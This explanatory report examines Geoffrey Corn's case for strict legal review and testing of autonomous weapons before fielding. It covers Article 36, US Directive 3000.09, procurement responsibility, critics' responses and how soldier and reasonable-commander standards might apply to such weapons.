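# Geoffrey Corn on legal review and testing of autonomous weapons

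## What a legal review of a new weapon has to decide

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor at Texas Tech University, opposes a blanket ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Corn would let a military issue them for use in operations only after legal review and testing give strong grounds to expect that they will follow the law of targeting at least as well as a trained human. Corn was a US Army intelligence officer from 1984 to 1992, a judge advocate (an Army lawyer) until 2004, and then chief of the Army's Law of War Branch for a year before becoming a law professor in 2005.

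Corn makes the argument most fully in a 2016 book chapter. The argument depends on the legal review of a new weapon, a procedure few people outside defence ministries encounter. Corn wants officials to use this review to settle, before the weapon is deployed, questions that the law mostly leaves to commanders in the field.

### Three rules of targeting

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs the conduct of war. Three of its rules largely determine whether a particular attack is lawful. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an army truck full of shells that is parked outside a village bakery.

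Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The truck is a military objective and the bakery is a civilian object, so the commander may aim at the truck but may not shell the whole street in the hope of hitting it. Proportionality bans an attack if the commander expects it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Two customers in the bakery might not rule out the strike if the shells are about to reach the front. The strike might be ruled out if there were forty customers, or if the commander learned that the truck was nearly empty. Precautions are the feasible steps a commander must take before and during an attack to spare civilians, such as checking by drone that the truck is carrying shells, waiting until the bakery shuts, or picking a smaller warhead.

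Buchan (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that compliance with all three rules depends on context, and that commanders usually judge it because they know the battlefield best. The law requires them to judge as a reasonable commander would with the same information.

### Article 36

The duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances" under the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. A weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances stays out of service, while reviewers set limits on one that would be unlawful only in some. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon,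 which a reviewer should clear for use against empty vehicles and buildings but not against people.

The article does not define its key terms, prescribe a method of review, or specify what evidence reviewers need or how much of it. A standing committee, a single defence official or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser can carry out the review, though Buchan doubts that people in the field could get the technical help needed to review AI. In practice, reviewers depend on test results, computer modelling and technical specifications, and therefore on the engineers who produce them. A state that buys a weapon abroad cannot simply adopt the seller's or another government's view that it is lawful. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, not possible misuse. Governments tend to keep the results secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough a review was.

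More than 170 states are party to the Protocol. The United States is not, so it matters whether the duty has also become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Buchan finds this hard to settle because, when nearly every state has joined a treaty, there is little practice outside it to examine. The wide membership and a similar duty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 suggest that the duty is customary, but few states appear to follow it. Buchan cites a 2019 article that put the number of countries known to conduct reviews at fewer than 20, so most parties are probably in breach. Israel and the United States are the only states outside the treaty known to conduct reviews. Israel praises reviews without calling them a customary duty. The United States conducts them under Defense Department policy and has stated that it does not regard Article 36 as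 customary law.

Buchan argues that the Geneva Conventions also create a binding duty to review new weapons. All parties, including the United States, must "respect and ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, which Buchan says a state cannot do without checking a weapon before fielding it. The International Committee of the Red Cross took a similar position in 2019. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36 because it need not begin while the weapon is still under study and it covers only the law of armed conflict.

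States have agreed on nothing more specific for autonomous weapons. At the November 2026 review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, they agreed to more talks (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026) but did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

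### Does the review cover targeting?

The reviewers of a new rifle ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a soldier can aim it at a particular target. These questions fall under weapons law, which concerns what the rifle is and what it does in normal use. Targeting law covers whether a soldier shoots a combatant or a civilian, and the reviewers leave that to the soldier and the soldier's commander. They can do so because a person will apply the targeting rules later, each time someone fires the rifle.

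Now suppose a unit sends up a small armed drone to search the district for an hour and destroy any ammunition truck it finds. The unit decides to launch, and after that nobody looks at the bakery. Whether the drone hits an ammunition truck or a bread van depends on its sensors and software, which are as much a part of the weapon as a rifle's calibre. A review of the drone's normal use therefore probably has to cover how well it tells one vehicle from another, and perhaps also whether it holds its fire when the bakery fills with people. If reviewers leave all of that to the user, as they do with the rifle, perhaps no one will check it.

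A reasonable reply is that a commander still chose the district, the hour and the type of target, and could have refused to launch with civilians nearby. US delegates to the UN talks make roughly this argument, according to Articles of War's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). They say existing law already requires human judgment on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that responsibility stays with commanders, operators and the people who design or approve the weapon. The reply is convincing for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles on the open sea. It becomes less convincing the longer and farther the drone flies, because what the commander knew at launch goes out of date.

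Few specialists think the old method of review can remain unchanged. Rain Liivoja and Sean Watts, who introduced Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), found widespread agreement that autonomy creates conceptual and methodological problems for reviewers, even among people who disagree about whether new law is needed.

Buchan would bring targeting law into the review by attaching conditions to a weapon's use. Reviewers cannot decide in advance whether a future attack will be proportionate, but they can ask whether the weapon makes it harder for commanders to obey the rules, and attach limits and guidance if it does. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that selects targets by pre-programmed criteria. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough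 ground and in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they use it only in conditions it can handle. If the technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan would have the reviewers confine it to defence, to stable surroundings or to direct human control, and reject it if such limits are not enough.

This approach works better for distinction than for proportionality. Testers can measure how often the vehicle confuses a civilian with a combatant under stated conditions. But the military value of a truckload of shells changes with the battle, so a peacetime checklist can't set it in advance. A commander also works through the checklist at launch, and conditions may change afterward, for example if fog comes down half an hour later.

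Colonel Damian Copeland proposes a bigger change in a 2025 book. According to the chapter plan listed by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, he keeps the traditional steps and adds a "functional" one for the tasks that the weapon performs itself. Reviewers identify the rules that govern each such function, decide what standard of compliance it has to meet, and describe the setting in which the weapon will perform it. They gather performance data and analyse the legal risk. They also decide how much human control the function needs, who answers for it, and whether the system is reliable, predictable and explainable enough to trust. Reviewers therefore apply targeting law directly to each function. Setting the standard of compliance is the difficult part, because a reviewer who knows how often the drone mistakes bread vans for ammunition trucks still has to decide how many mistakes are too many.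 Corn's comparison with a trained human is one proposal for setting that limit.

Copeland and Buchan also differ on when a review ends. Copeland would continue it throughout the weapon's life, reviewing its functions again after it enters service. Buchan would count a weapon as "new" again only after a material change, such as modifying cyber-defence software to strike back at enemy networks, but not making a drone lighter to save fuel. This test is awkward for a weapon that keeps learning in service, because its behaviour can drift without any single modification that would trigger a review. Buchan concedes that such systems may develop new and unlawful behaviour after testing, which is a reason to prefer Copeland's schedule for them.

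### What the United States requires

For autonomous weapons, the United States adds a layer of policy on top of its ordinary legal reviews. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, introduced this policy, and the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it. The two versions differ on several points, but both require rigorous verification of hardware and software and realistic testing, including analysis of unexpected behaviour, with more testing after later changes. Both also call for a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

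| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing, training and doctrine | To "ensure" that the weapon functions as anticipated | To give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Senior approval before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
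| Senior approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
| Autonomous weapons exempt from senior approval | Supervised systems for local defence of crewed sites and platforms, with no human targets; non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Much the same, plus supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment |
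| Waiver in urgent military need | Possible, except for the legal review | Possible, with no stated exception |

"Sufficient confidence" describes what tests can deliver more fairly than "ensure", but the 2023 text contains no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The under secretary for research and engineering is to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive contains no comparison with a human soldier. The looser waiver clause probably matters less than it seems, because a separate paragraph that the waiver doesn't cover still requires the services to have every autonomous weapon they acquire legally reviewed.

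It is unclear how often senior officials have used the procedure. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 congressional research report whose author knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review under the 2012 version. At a January 2023 briefing, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo for what the administration now calls the Department of War. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that the memo had "apparently removed" the rule that operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The memo's public text (Department of War, 2026) does not support this, since it does not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgment and repeals nothing by name.

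The memo put new pressure on testing. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The memo also orders the department's chief digital and AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with it. Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it. The memo also has a classified annex, which may contain more.

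The directive remained in force after the memo. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum instructing the secretary to issue an updated directive on autonomy in weapon systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* gives the deadline as 90 days, which ended on 3 September. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June to object to a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) described the directive as the core Pentagon policy document on the subject since January 2023, and asked how the department would offset the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update; as of early December 2026, the January 2023 version is the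 last one known to be in force.

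## Corn's case for proving compliance before a weapon is fielded

Article 36 requires a review but does not specify how well an autonomous weapon must comply with the law. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, looks for an answer in how armies treat soldiers. Soldiers also choose targets themselves, sometimes unlawfully, but states may still send them to fight. Corn asks what makes this lawful and what officials would have to establish about a machine for the same reasons to apply to it. He has in mind advanced machines that would use artificial intelligence to reproduce human reasoning.

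### Why a state may send soldiers

Corn calls the soldier an autonomous weapon system, a label he admits may sound inhuman. Training cannot reproduce every situation a soldier will meet, so an army trains soldiers' judgment and relies on it, though some will misuse it. An army can therefore never have complete "compliance confidence", Corn's term for how sure one can be beforehand that a soldier or weapon will comply with the law of armed conflict. He argues that sending soldiers is still lawful because the law presumes that they will use their judgment within limits set by "responsible command", meaning officers who train them, give them orders and discipline them.

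Corn finds this presumption in the rules on who may fight. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I defines armed forces as organised units under a command that answers for its subordinates' conduct, with a disciplinary system to enforce the law. A civilian who works for an army in the field, for example, could easily meet three of the four traditional conditions for combatant status by carrying arms openly, wearing a distinctive sign and obeying the law of armed conflict. The civilian would still not be a combatant without meeting the fourth condition, which is being under responsible command. On Corn's reading, the law allows people to fight only if someone else is in a position to shape their judgment.

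Recruits learn in basic training to obey orders, including orders to hold their fire when their instinct is to shoot. Their unit commander then trains them further, sets the tone of the unit and punishes violations. A field commander can do none of this with a machine, whose decision-making is already set when it arrives. Corn's nearest human comparison is a replacement soldier who goes straight from basic training into combat. Unlike the machine, even that recruit will start to absorb the unit's attitudes on arrival. The commander has to "take on faith" that the machine will obey the law.

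Corn argues that a field commander cannot exercise over a machine the sort of command that makes the use of a soldier lawful. Only the people who design, test and buy the machine can shape how it decides, so he moves the main legal check to development and procurement. He also wants that check to produce more confidence in the machine's compliance than an army needs in a new soldier's.

Corn probably understates how much control a field commander has. An officer who sees a weapon mistake tractors for armoured vehicles can stop using it and tell the makers why. This control is cruder than training a soldier, and it comes too late for people the weapon has already hit, so the case for checking first still holds.

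Corn opposes a ban for the same reason. If a machine can meet the test, the justification for using soldiers also applies to the machine, and Corn sees no reason in principle to limit it to non-lethal force. He argues that such a limit would give the enemy an "unjustified windfall". But the machine would have to recognise when a wounded or surrendering enemy is no longer a lawful target, and when to offer a chance to surrender.

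He adds two practical arguments. The first is that states will want these weapons because they fear casualties, companies can profit from them, and they could allow a quick response to a crisis. The second is that a ban on weapons that can comply with the law might convince soldiers that the people who wrote it don't understand war, so that they only pretend to follow it. The evidence for the second argument is thin. Corn cites the fact that major military powers have refused to join treaties such as the ban on cluster munitions, but a state can stay out of one treaty and still take the rest of the law seriously.

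### The landmine and the Phalanx

Corn tests the idea on two weapons that already act without a human decision. Weight or movement sets off an anti-personnel landmine, which cannot distinguish an enemy from a civilian or a friendly soldier. The Phalanx, a gun on warships that fires automatically at incoming missiles, also has no meaningful ability to make those distinctions. Many states have joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the Phalanx has caused no comparable alarm.

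The gun and the mine differ in where they operate. An object flying low and very fast towards a warship at sea is almost certainly a missile, and civilians are seldom close enough for the gun to harm them. A mine lies where anyone may step on it. Corn explains US policy on mines in the same way: the United States declined to join the ban, but it relied on mines that destroy themselves after a fairly short time and restricted where troops may lay them.

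The Phalanx weakens the analogy with the soldier because it lacks a trained sailor's judgment but is still acceptable, since its surroundings give it very little opportunity to attack the wrong thing. Designers can therefore achieve compliance confidence by building a machine that is better at distinguishing targets or by restricting a simple machine to a simple setting. The second method fails once somebody moves the weapon. In a harbour under an airport's approach path, the same gun may have to tell an airliner from a missile. Somebody therefore has to write the restriction down and make sure that commanders follow it.

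### Three safeguards, applied to a radar hunter

Corn proposes three safeguards. He lists suppressing enemy air defences among the jobs a future weapon might do. An air force might, for example, want a drone that finds and destroys air-defence radars on its own. Israel's Harpy is a simple weapon of this kind. Its maker has advertised it as autonomously detecting and destroying transmitting radars, but has also said that a human always takes part in acquiring targets.

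The command that wants the drone must first define its "task and purpose", a formula Corn borrows from military orders. A unit's task might be to breach an obstacle, and its purpose to let friendly troops through. The command has to state the effect it wants, the method and any limits on use. Here the task could be to destroy radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles, and the purpose to open a corridor for bombers. The drone's use could be limited to six hours and to a strip of country 30 kilometres wide, well away from any civilian airport. Reviewers can check the drone against this wording. "Enemy radars" might include a weather station or an air traffic control tower, but if the task specifies "radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles", the engineers must show that the drone can tell the difference.

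Corn compares this with the ordinary practice of matching troops to missions. A commander should avoid sending a unit trained for high-intensity combat on a peacekeeping mission, and Corn cites an inquiry that blamed abuses by American soldiers in Kosovo on their training. But a statement of task and purpose helps only if it is narrow. Another of Corn's examples describes a weapon that closes with and attacks enemy ground forces in a populated area, and that description excludes very little.

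National authorities must then set compliance standards, build them into development, and bar any weapon from service until it meets them. For the radar hunter, the standards might cover how often it may mistake a civilian radar for a military one, whether it breaks off when the signal stops, and what it does when the enemy jams its navigation. Corn gives no figures, and Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, explain why figures are hard to agree on. Commanders must verify a target with whatever certainty they can reasonably reach in the circumstances, but nobody has settled whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Developers also cannot list every circumstance that would call for more or less certainty.

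Corn treats the question of how officials would validate such standards as complex and "beyond the scope" of judging whether the weapons could be lawful. He relies instead on a default rule that the weapon stays out of service if the technology cannot meet the standards or nobody can verify that it does. Much depends on officials following this rule when a project is late and the armed forces want the weapon.

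Legal review is the last safeguard, and Corn makes four demands of it:

1. Any state considering autonomous weapons must set up a formal review programme if it has none.
2. Only lawyers with a high degree of competence in the law of armed conflict and international law should carry out the reviews.
3. Those lawyers must have the opportunity to understand the weapon's artificial intelligence in depth.
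4. The state must set standards for review and validation that provide a high level of compliance confidence before fielding.

The fourth demand largely repeats the safeguard of national standards. The third may be the hardest to meet, because engineers would have to explain the technology in terms that lawyers can criticise, and the lawyers would have to know what to ask.

The lawyers reviewing the radar-hunting drone might learn that it recognises a radar by its signal and cannot detect people nearby. If the enemy puts a radar on the roof of an apartment block, the drone will correctly identify a military objective and may kill the families underneath. It would pass a test of distinction but could still carry out a disproportionate attack. The lawyers could restrict it to areas without civilians, which would make it acceptable for much the same reason as the Phalanx. They could also send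 it back for a camera and software that calls off attacks near homes, then require new tests. If neither solution worked, Corn would not let the air force field it. If the restriction worked, the officer launching the drone would receive it with those limits attached and have little left to decide except where and when to use it.

### Corn's reading of the US directive

Corn presents the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 as a sign that the Pentagon was already considering a similar approach. According to the chapter, the directive requires an autonomous weapon to be capable of judgment "analogous to that of a human" in decisions involving distinction or proportionality.

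The directive's text does not require this. The Department of Defense wanted commanders and operators to be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The weapon itself must finish an attack within the time its users intended, or else stop or ask for human input. It does not have to weigh civilian harm as a person would. The directive also excludes mines, which Corn describes as "quintessentially autonomous".

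Parts of Corn's summary roughly match the policy's text. He lists fail-safes that let a human intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, which resembles the rule about stopping or asking for input. But another item on the list ends in a question mark ("robustness harder to ensure than simply ethical decision making?") and looks more like a lecture note than a legal requirement. Earlier in the chapter, Corn describes the policy as requiring some human involvement in targeting, which is closer to its text.

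Corn's main argument is based on how command works, not on the directive. But the mistake makes his position look more official than it was. The directive relies on the judgment of commanders and operators, while Corn expects field commanders to have very little influence over how the weapon behaves in combat. Human Rights Watch thinks the directive's 2023 replacement did not radically change the policy.

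### When industry builds first

Corn's safeguards are based on a process in which a military command states what it needs and engineers then build it. Sari and Evans find that in Britain, companies now often develop products first. Helsing and Anduril, for example, build drones and software with private investment and then offer them to the Ministry of Defence. Article 36 does not apply to a company that develops a weapon independently of government. The legal review may therefore begin only when the ministry decides to fund or buy a product, by which time the design may be nearly finished.

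A ministry that discovers a legal fault at that stage can pay for a redesign, restrict the weapon so heavily that it is of little use, or abandon it. Sari and Evans expect the pressure to compromise on legal requirements to grow with the money already spent and the urgency of the need for the weapon. Some products may not be reviewed at all. In their analysis, software that only recommends targets to a commander is neither a weapon nor a means or method of warfare, even though a commander who trusts it may break the law as a result.

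Sari and Evans want Britain's Ministry of Defence to work out what the law requires of particular kinds of system, turn that into performance requirements and tell companies early. The law and ethics section of JSP 936, the ministry's main directive on responsible AI, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. The directive tells developers to get their own legal advice, but most British AI companies are small, and many have no lawyer on staff, let alone one who knows the law of armed conflict. Even a company with excellent lawyers can't decide how Britain interprets its obligations. Sari and Evans would have the ministry's own weapons reviewers advise industry, though the reviewers have neither the mandate nor, at present, the staff to do so.

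This supports Corn's emphasis on the early stages but shows that procurement may be too late. If a start-up had already built the radar hunter without a camera, the air force would be tempted to write a task and purpose to suit the product. Meeting a published requirement to call off attacks near homes would have cost the company far less during design. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* also treats procurement as a tool that governments already have but discuss far less than Article 36.

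Sari and Evans also expect more of the field commander than Corn does. Commanders may rely on other people's testing, but they must have enough reassurance that the system operates lawfully, consider other information reasonably available and see that someone monitors its performance. Attacking on a system's recommendation without such reassurance would be "no better than flipping a coin". This position is closer to existing law than Corn's, in which the commander takes the machine on faith, because the duty of precautions binds whoever plans or decides on an attack. Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, favors a still broader focus. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), Regan argues that the debate dwells too much on the final moments of targeting, even though the outcome depends on a whole system of people, machines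 and institutional rules.

### Procurement responsibility

Corn wants the officials who approve weapons to have a personal reason to be careful. His model is command responsibility, which can make a commander criminally liable for subordinates' violations. A commander who shares a subordinate's criminal intent and contributes to the crime is an ordinary accomplice. A more controversial rule covers commanders who had no such intent but should have known that violations would occur. Corn traces this rule to the US Supreme Court's 1946 decision on the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. It gives commanders a strong incentive to train their troops, supervise them and respond to signs of misconduct.

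Corn argues that this incentive acts on the wrong person when the weapon is autonomous, because the field commander cannot train the machine. His proposal of procurement responsibility would shift the incentive to the military or civilian official who approved the weapon. That official would be criminally responsible if the weapon violated the law of armed conflict and the procurement process had been objectively insufficient to ensure compliance. Corn wants the decision-maker to carry this burden, not the technicians or legal advisers. Field commanders would remain liable if they used a weapon intending to break the law.

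Corn concedes that command responsibility depends on command, which procurement officials rarely have. The doctrine can reach civilian superiors, but only if they have authority over the people who committed the violations. As it stands, he writes, the doctrine "will not support the weight" of being extended to procurement officials. He argues, however, that it ultimately punishes a culpable failure to prevent foreseeable violations, and that an official who approves an inadequately tested weapon fails in the same way. This is a reason to change the law, but procurement responsibility remains a proposal until a state adopts it or a treaty establishes it. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, also conclude that the theory of command responsibility will need to shift for such weapons.

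A new rule would face at least two other problems. Command responsibility normally starts from a subordinate's crime, but a machine cannot have a criminal intention, so the official might be answering for a crime that nobody committed. Defining a separate offence of recklessly or negligently approving a weapon would be simpler. The rule would also have to say who "the official" is. Under the US directive, three senior officials approve most of the weapons that concern Corn, and each could blame the other two. A careful official would not be liable for a failure that nobody could have foreseen. That is fair to the official, but it leaves the victims with no one to hold responsible.

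### Anderson's response

Corn circulated a draft of the argument in 2014. Kenneth Anderson (2014), a law professor at American University, welcomed it in *Readings* but called it a relatively rough working draft. Anderson liked its frankness in treating victory and protecting one's own troops as good reasons to develop weapons. Writers on the subject, including Anderson, had sometimes treated protecting civilians as the only moral value at stake.

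Anderson doubted that autonomous weapons put commanders in a new position. A pilot who fires a missile over the horizon relies on information that the pilot can't check, as does a crew below decks that fires at a set of coordinates. Everyone in a large military depends on other people and machines. This weakens Corn's claim that commanders who use autonomous weapons are uniquely forced to trust. But the crew's coordinates were produced for a particular attack on a particular target, while the user of an autonomous weapon relies on a judgment about its design, perhaps made years earlier, for attacks that no one had yet imagined. Anderson recognised this difference. Because validation concerns the system's design, he broadly accepted both procurement responsibility and Corn's demand for more confidence than a commander would need in a soldier.

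His main reservation was that Corn's rules on accountability suited machines far more advanced than any then expected. Corn's chapter similarly conceded two years later that truly autonomous weapons seemed unlikely to be available in the foreseeable future. Simpler autonomous weapons arrived sooner, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024, probably the first such deaths. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

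A weapon that attacks everything in an area is more like a minefield than a well-trained soldier, so Anderson's doubt about the kind of machine has held up fairly well. Corn's safeguards still apply to such a weapon, because nobody can teach the drone restraint after launch and, as with the mine and the Phalanx, whether its use is lawful depends heavily on who else is in the area.

Corn doubted that commanders would want the advanced machines. US Army doctrine favours "mission command", in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and trust subordinates to find a way. That trust grows between people who train and serve together. Corn places responsibility at the procurement stage because commanders lack influence over the machine, but that lack of influence may also be the "Achilles heel" that makes armies hesitate to buy it. This fits poorly with the chapter's earlier claim that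 such weapons are very likely to be developed.

The 2016 chapter is the latest full statement of Corn's view found for this report. CILRAP (2026), an international law research centre, recorded a conversation of about 100 minutes with Corn in Florence on 22 March 2026. The published list of topics includes weapons review procedures for AI systems, but it does not show whether Corn has changed his position.

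## The trained soldier and the reasonable commander as standards

In the chapter, Corn measures an autonomous weapon against a soldier in several ways. Some of these comparisons concern performance, meaning how often the weapon obeys the law. Others concern compliance confidence, meaning how sure officials must be of that performance.

| Corn's demand | What it concerns | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
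| Confidence "analogous to – or perhaps even greater than" that for a soldier | Confidence | The soldier in general |
| Reasoning "at least as effectively as should be expected" | Performance | The best-trained soldier |
| Confidence "greater than" and "substantially higher than" that for a soldier | Confidence | A soldier who has finished training but is new to the unit |
| "No reason to demand more" when weighing civilian harm | The kind of judgment the weapon must be able to make | A soldier in close combat |

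### The same error rate, with more proof

Suppose, using invented figures, that in two of every thousand engagements an army's best-trained infantry fire on someone they should have spared. The army could require a new weapon to perform no worse. It could also require 95 per cent confidence that the weapon meets this limit, even though it sends recruits to the front when it is only 70 per cent confident that each of them does. These demands are compatible, so Corn does not contradict himself by asking that a weapon perform as well as a trained soldier and that an army be more confident in the weapon than in the soldier.

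This reading also makes sense of the change in comparison from the best-trained soldier to the new one. The best-trained soldier sets the level of performance. A commander knows least about the new soldier, so confidence "substantially higher" than the commander has in that soldier may still be lower than a captain's confidence in a sergeant after two years together.

Corn first suggests that confidence in the weapon should "perhaps" exceed confidence in a soldier, and later insists that it must. The later version is the better guide to his view, because he gives reasons for it. He also says there is no reason to demand more of the weapon than of a human soldier. But armies don't deploy only their best-trained soldiers, so a weapon that has to match the best already faces a higher standard than most soldiers do. His remark is consistent with the rest of his argument only if it concerns which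 judgments the weapon must be able to make, not how often it must get them right.

Corn also leaves it unclear whether the standard is what the best-trained soldiers actually do or what an army "should" expect of them. Testers could in principle measure what soldiers do, but a standard based on what an army should expect could be much stricter, since the law requires every soldier to obey it every time.

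### Why Corn wants more confidence, but not certainty

In March 2012 Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, an American soldier on his fourth deployment, left his base in Kandahar province, Afghanistan, and killed 16 civilians. Corn cites Bales as perhaps a prime example of a defect in human judgment that nobody can see until it is too late. He argues that software is open to objective inspection, and that experts should be able to "debug" it with far more certainty than is possible with a person. Testing would have to show whether they can. But Bales is an odd example, because he committed murder and did not misjudge a target. The case shows how little an army may know about its own soldiers, but not how often well-meaning soldiers shoot the wrong person, which is the rate a weapon would have to match.

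Corn's other reason for requiring greater confidence in the weapon is that the field commander lacks influence over it. Inspecting the software would make that confidence possible. If the software turned out to be as hard to inspect as a sergeant's mind, the confidence would still be necessary but nobody could achieve it, and Corn's default rule would keep the weapon out of service.

Corn asks that validation of an autonomous weapon reduce the risk of violations, as training and discipline do for soldiers. It need not remove the risk, because no army can be certain that its soldiers will never commit violations. The reviewing lawyer's task is to advise whether the weapon can do its job with "minimal risk of unacceptable error".

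This is a good argument against banning a weapon because it might one day kill a civilian unlawfully, since the same rule would also ban infantry. But it shows only that some risk is acceptable. The terms "minimal" and "unacceptable" don't specify how much.

### The reasonable commander

International lawyers usually judge an attack by a different human standard, that of the "reasonable military commander". A committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). In its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), the committee suggested that such a commander should decide how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. A human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh harm against advantage differently, and commanders from different armies would not always agree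 in close cases. The committee still expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

The tribunal's judges used a similar test in 2003 in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. According to the ICTY summary of the case, the judges also applied a reasonable-person test to distinction. Where a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

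Both tests judge a past decision by what the person who made it could have known. Corn's comparison with the soldier applies to a type of weapon before anyone has used it. A weapon that makes a mistake in every third attack should fail Corn's test, even if a commander could reasonably make the same mistake once and pass the legal test.

Corn's chapter does not use the phrase "reasonable commander". The closest he comes is saying that the weapon should function consistently with the standards of the "responsible" command. He has written separately about attack decisions in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Proof Component* (2012), *The Humanitarian Regulation of Hostilities* (2018) and *Attack Decision-Making* (2019). All three subtitles refer to context, and two refer to reasonableness. The 2012 title also refers to a proposal about how much proof a targeting judgment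 needs and a lesson from the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures in US law.

Going by these titles, Corn would probably judge a commander's attack by whether it was reasonable in context. The soldier standard is his own, but applying the reasonableness test to a machine is an inference from his other work, not a position he takes in the chapter.

### Close combat and planned attacks

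Corn's contrast between soldiers in close combat and a battle staff planning an attack gives a reason to use both standards. Soldiers clearing a building make "swift and ad hoc" judgments, mostly about who is an enemy, and nobody expects them to weigh civilian harm against military advantage as carefully as a staff with maps, lawyers and more time. A machine that replaces those soldiers would need to make split-second judgments of distinction but might not need to do "sophisticated proportionality balancing".

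The trained soldier is the natural comparison for a robot that clears buildings. A drone that chooses when to bomb a headquarters should be compared with the commander and staff who would otherwise have planned the strike, because the standard for an infantryman would leave out most of the work that makes a planned attack lawful.

Wood (2026) refines this standard in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. It is unlawful to attack soldiers whom the attacker should recognise as too badly wounded to defend themselves, but what an attacker should recognise depends on the attacker's position. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before they shoot, while the pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench can do neither. Wood concludes that what one can expect of a weapon depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting. A small drone hovering two metres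 above the trench should therefore have to meet the infantryman's standard, even if the air force owns it.

Corn's standard for the robot that clears buildings is probably too lenient. Soldiers get some allowance for quick decisions because hesitating may kill them. Corn concedes that this danger does not apply to a machine, and an army may well prefer losing a robot to shooting a child. The duty of precautions also supports a stricter standard, since a robot can often wait another second and look again. But soldiers following the robot may die while it waits, and Corn values keeping the enemy off balance. Still, when the robot is alone, there is a reason to demand more of it than of a human.

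### A headquarters at noon

Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, usually with five to ten civilians inside and a few dozen more in the office building next door during working hours. Suppose a bomb dropped at noon would probably kill eight civilians in the headquarters and ten next door. By eight in the evening, the offices will be empty and only three cleaners will be left in the headquarters. The headquarters staff are preparing an offensive that intelligence officers expect within two days.

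One commander strikes at noon because the offensive could start that afternoon, and hundreds of soldiers may die if the headquarters is still working when it does. The commander judges that eighteen civilian deaths, though terrible, are not excessive compared with that. Another commander with the same intelligence waits until evening, reasoning that the offensive will probably not start before then, so an eight-hour delay would do little harm and killing fifteen more people to avoid it would be excessive.

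Both commanders are reasonable, and the NATO committee's approach allows for both. The Galić wording is less favorable to the commander who strikes at noon. Read literally, the test is whether a reasonable person *could* have expected excessive casualties, and the other commander did. Courts have good reason not to read it this way, because they would convict people for being on the losing side of an honest disagreement.

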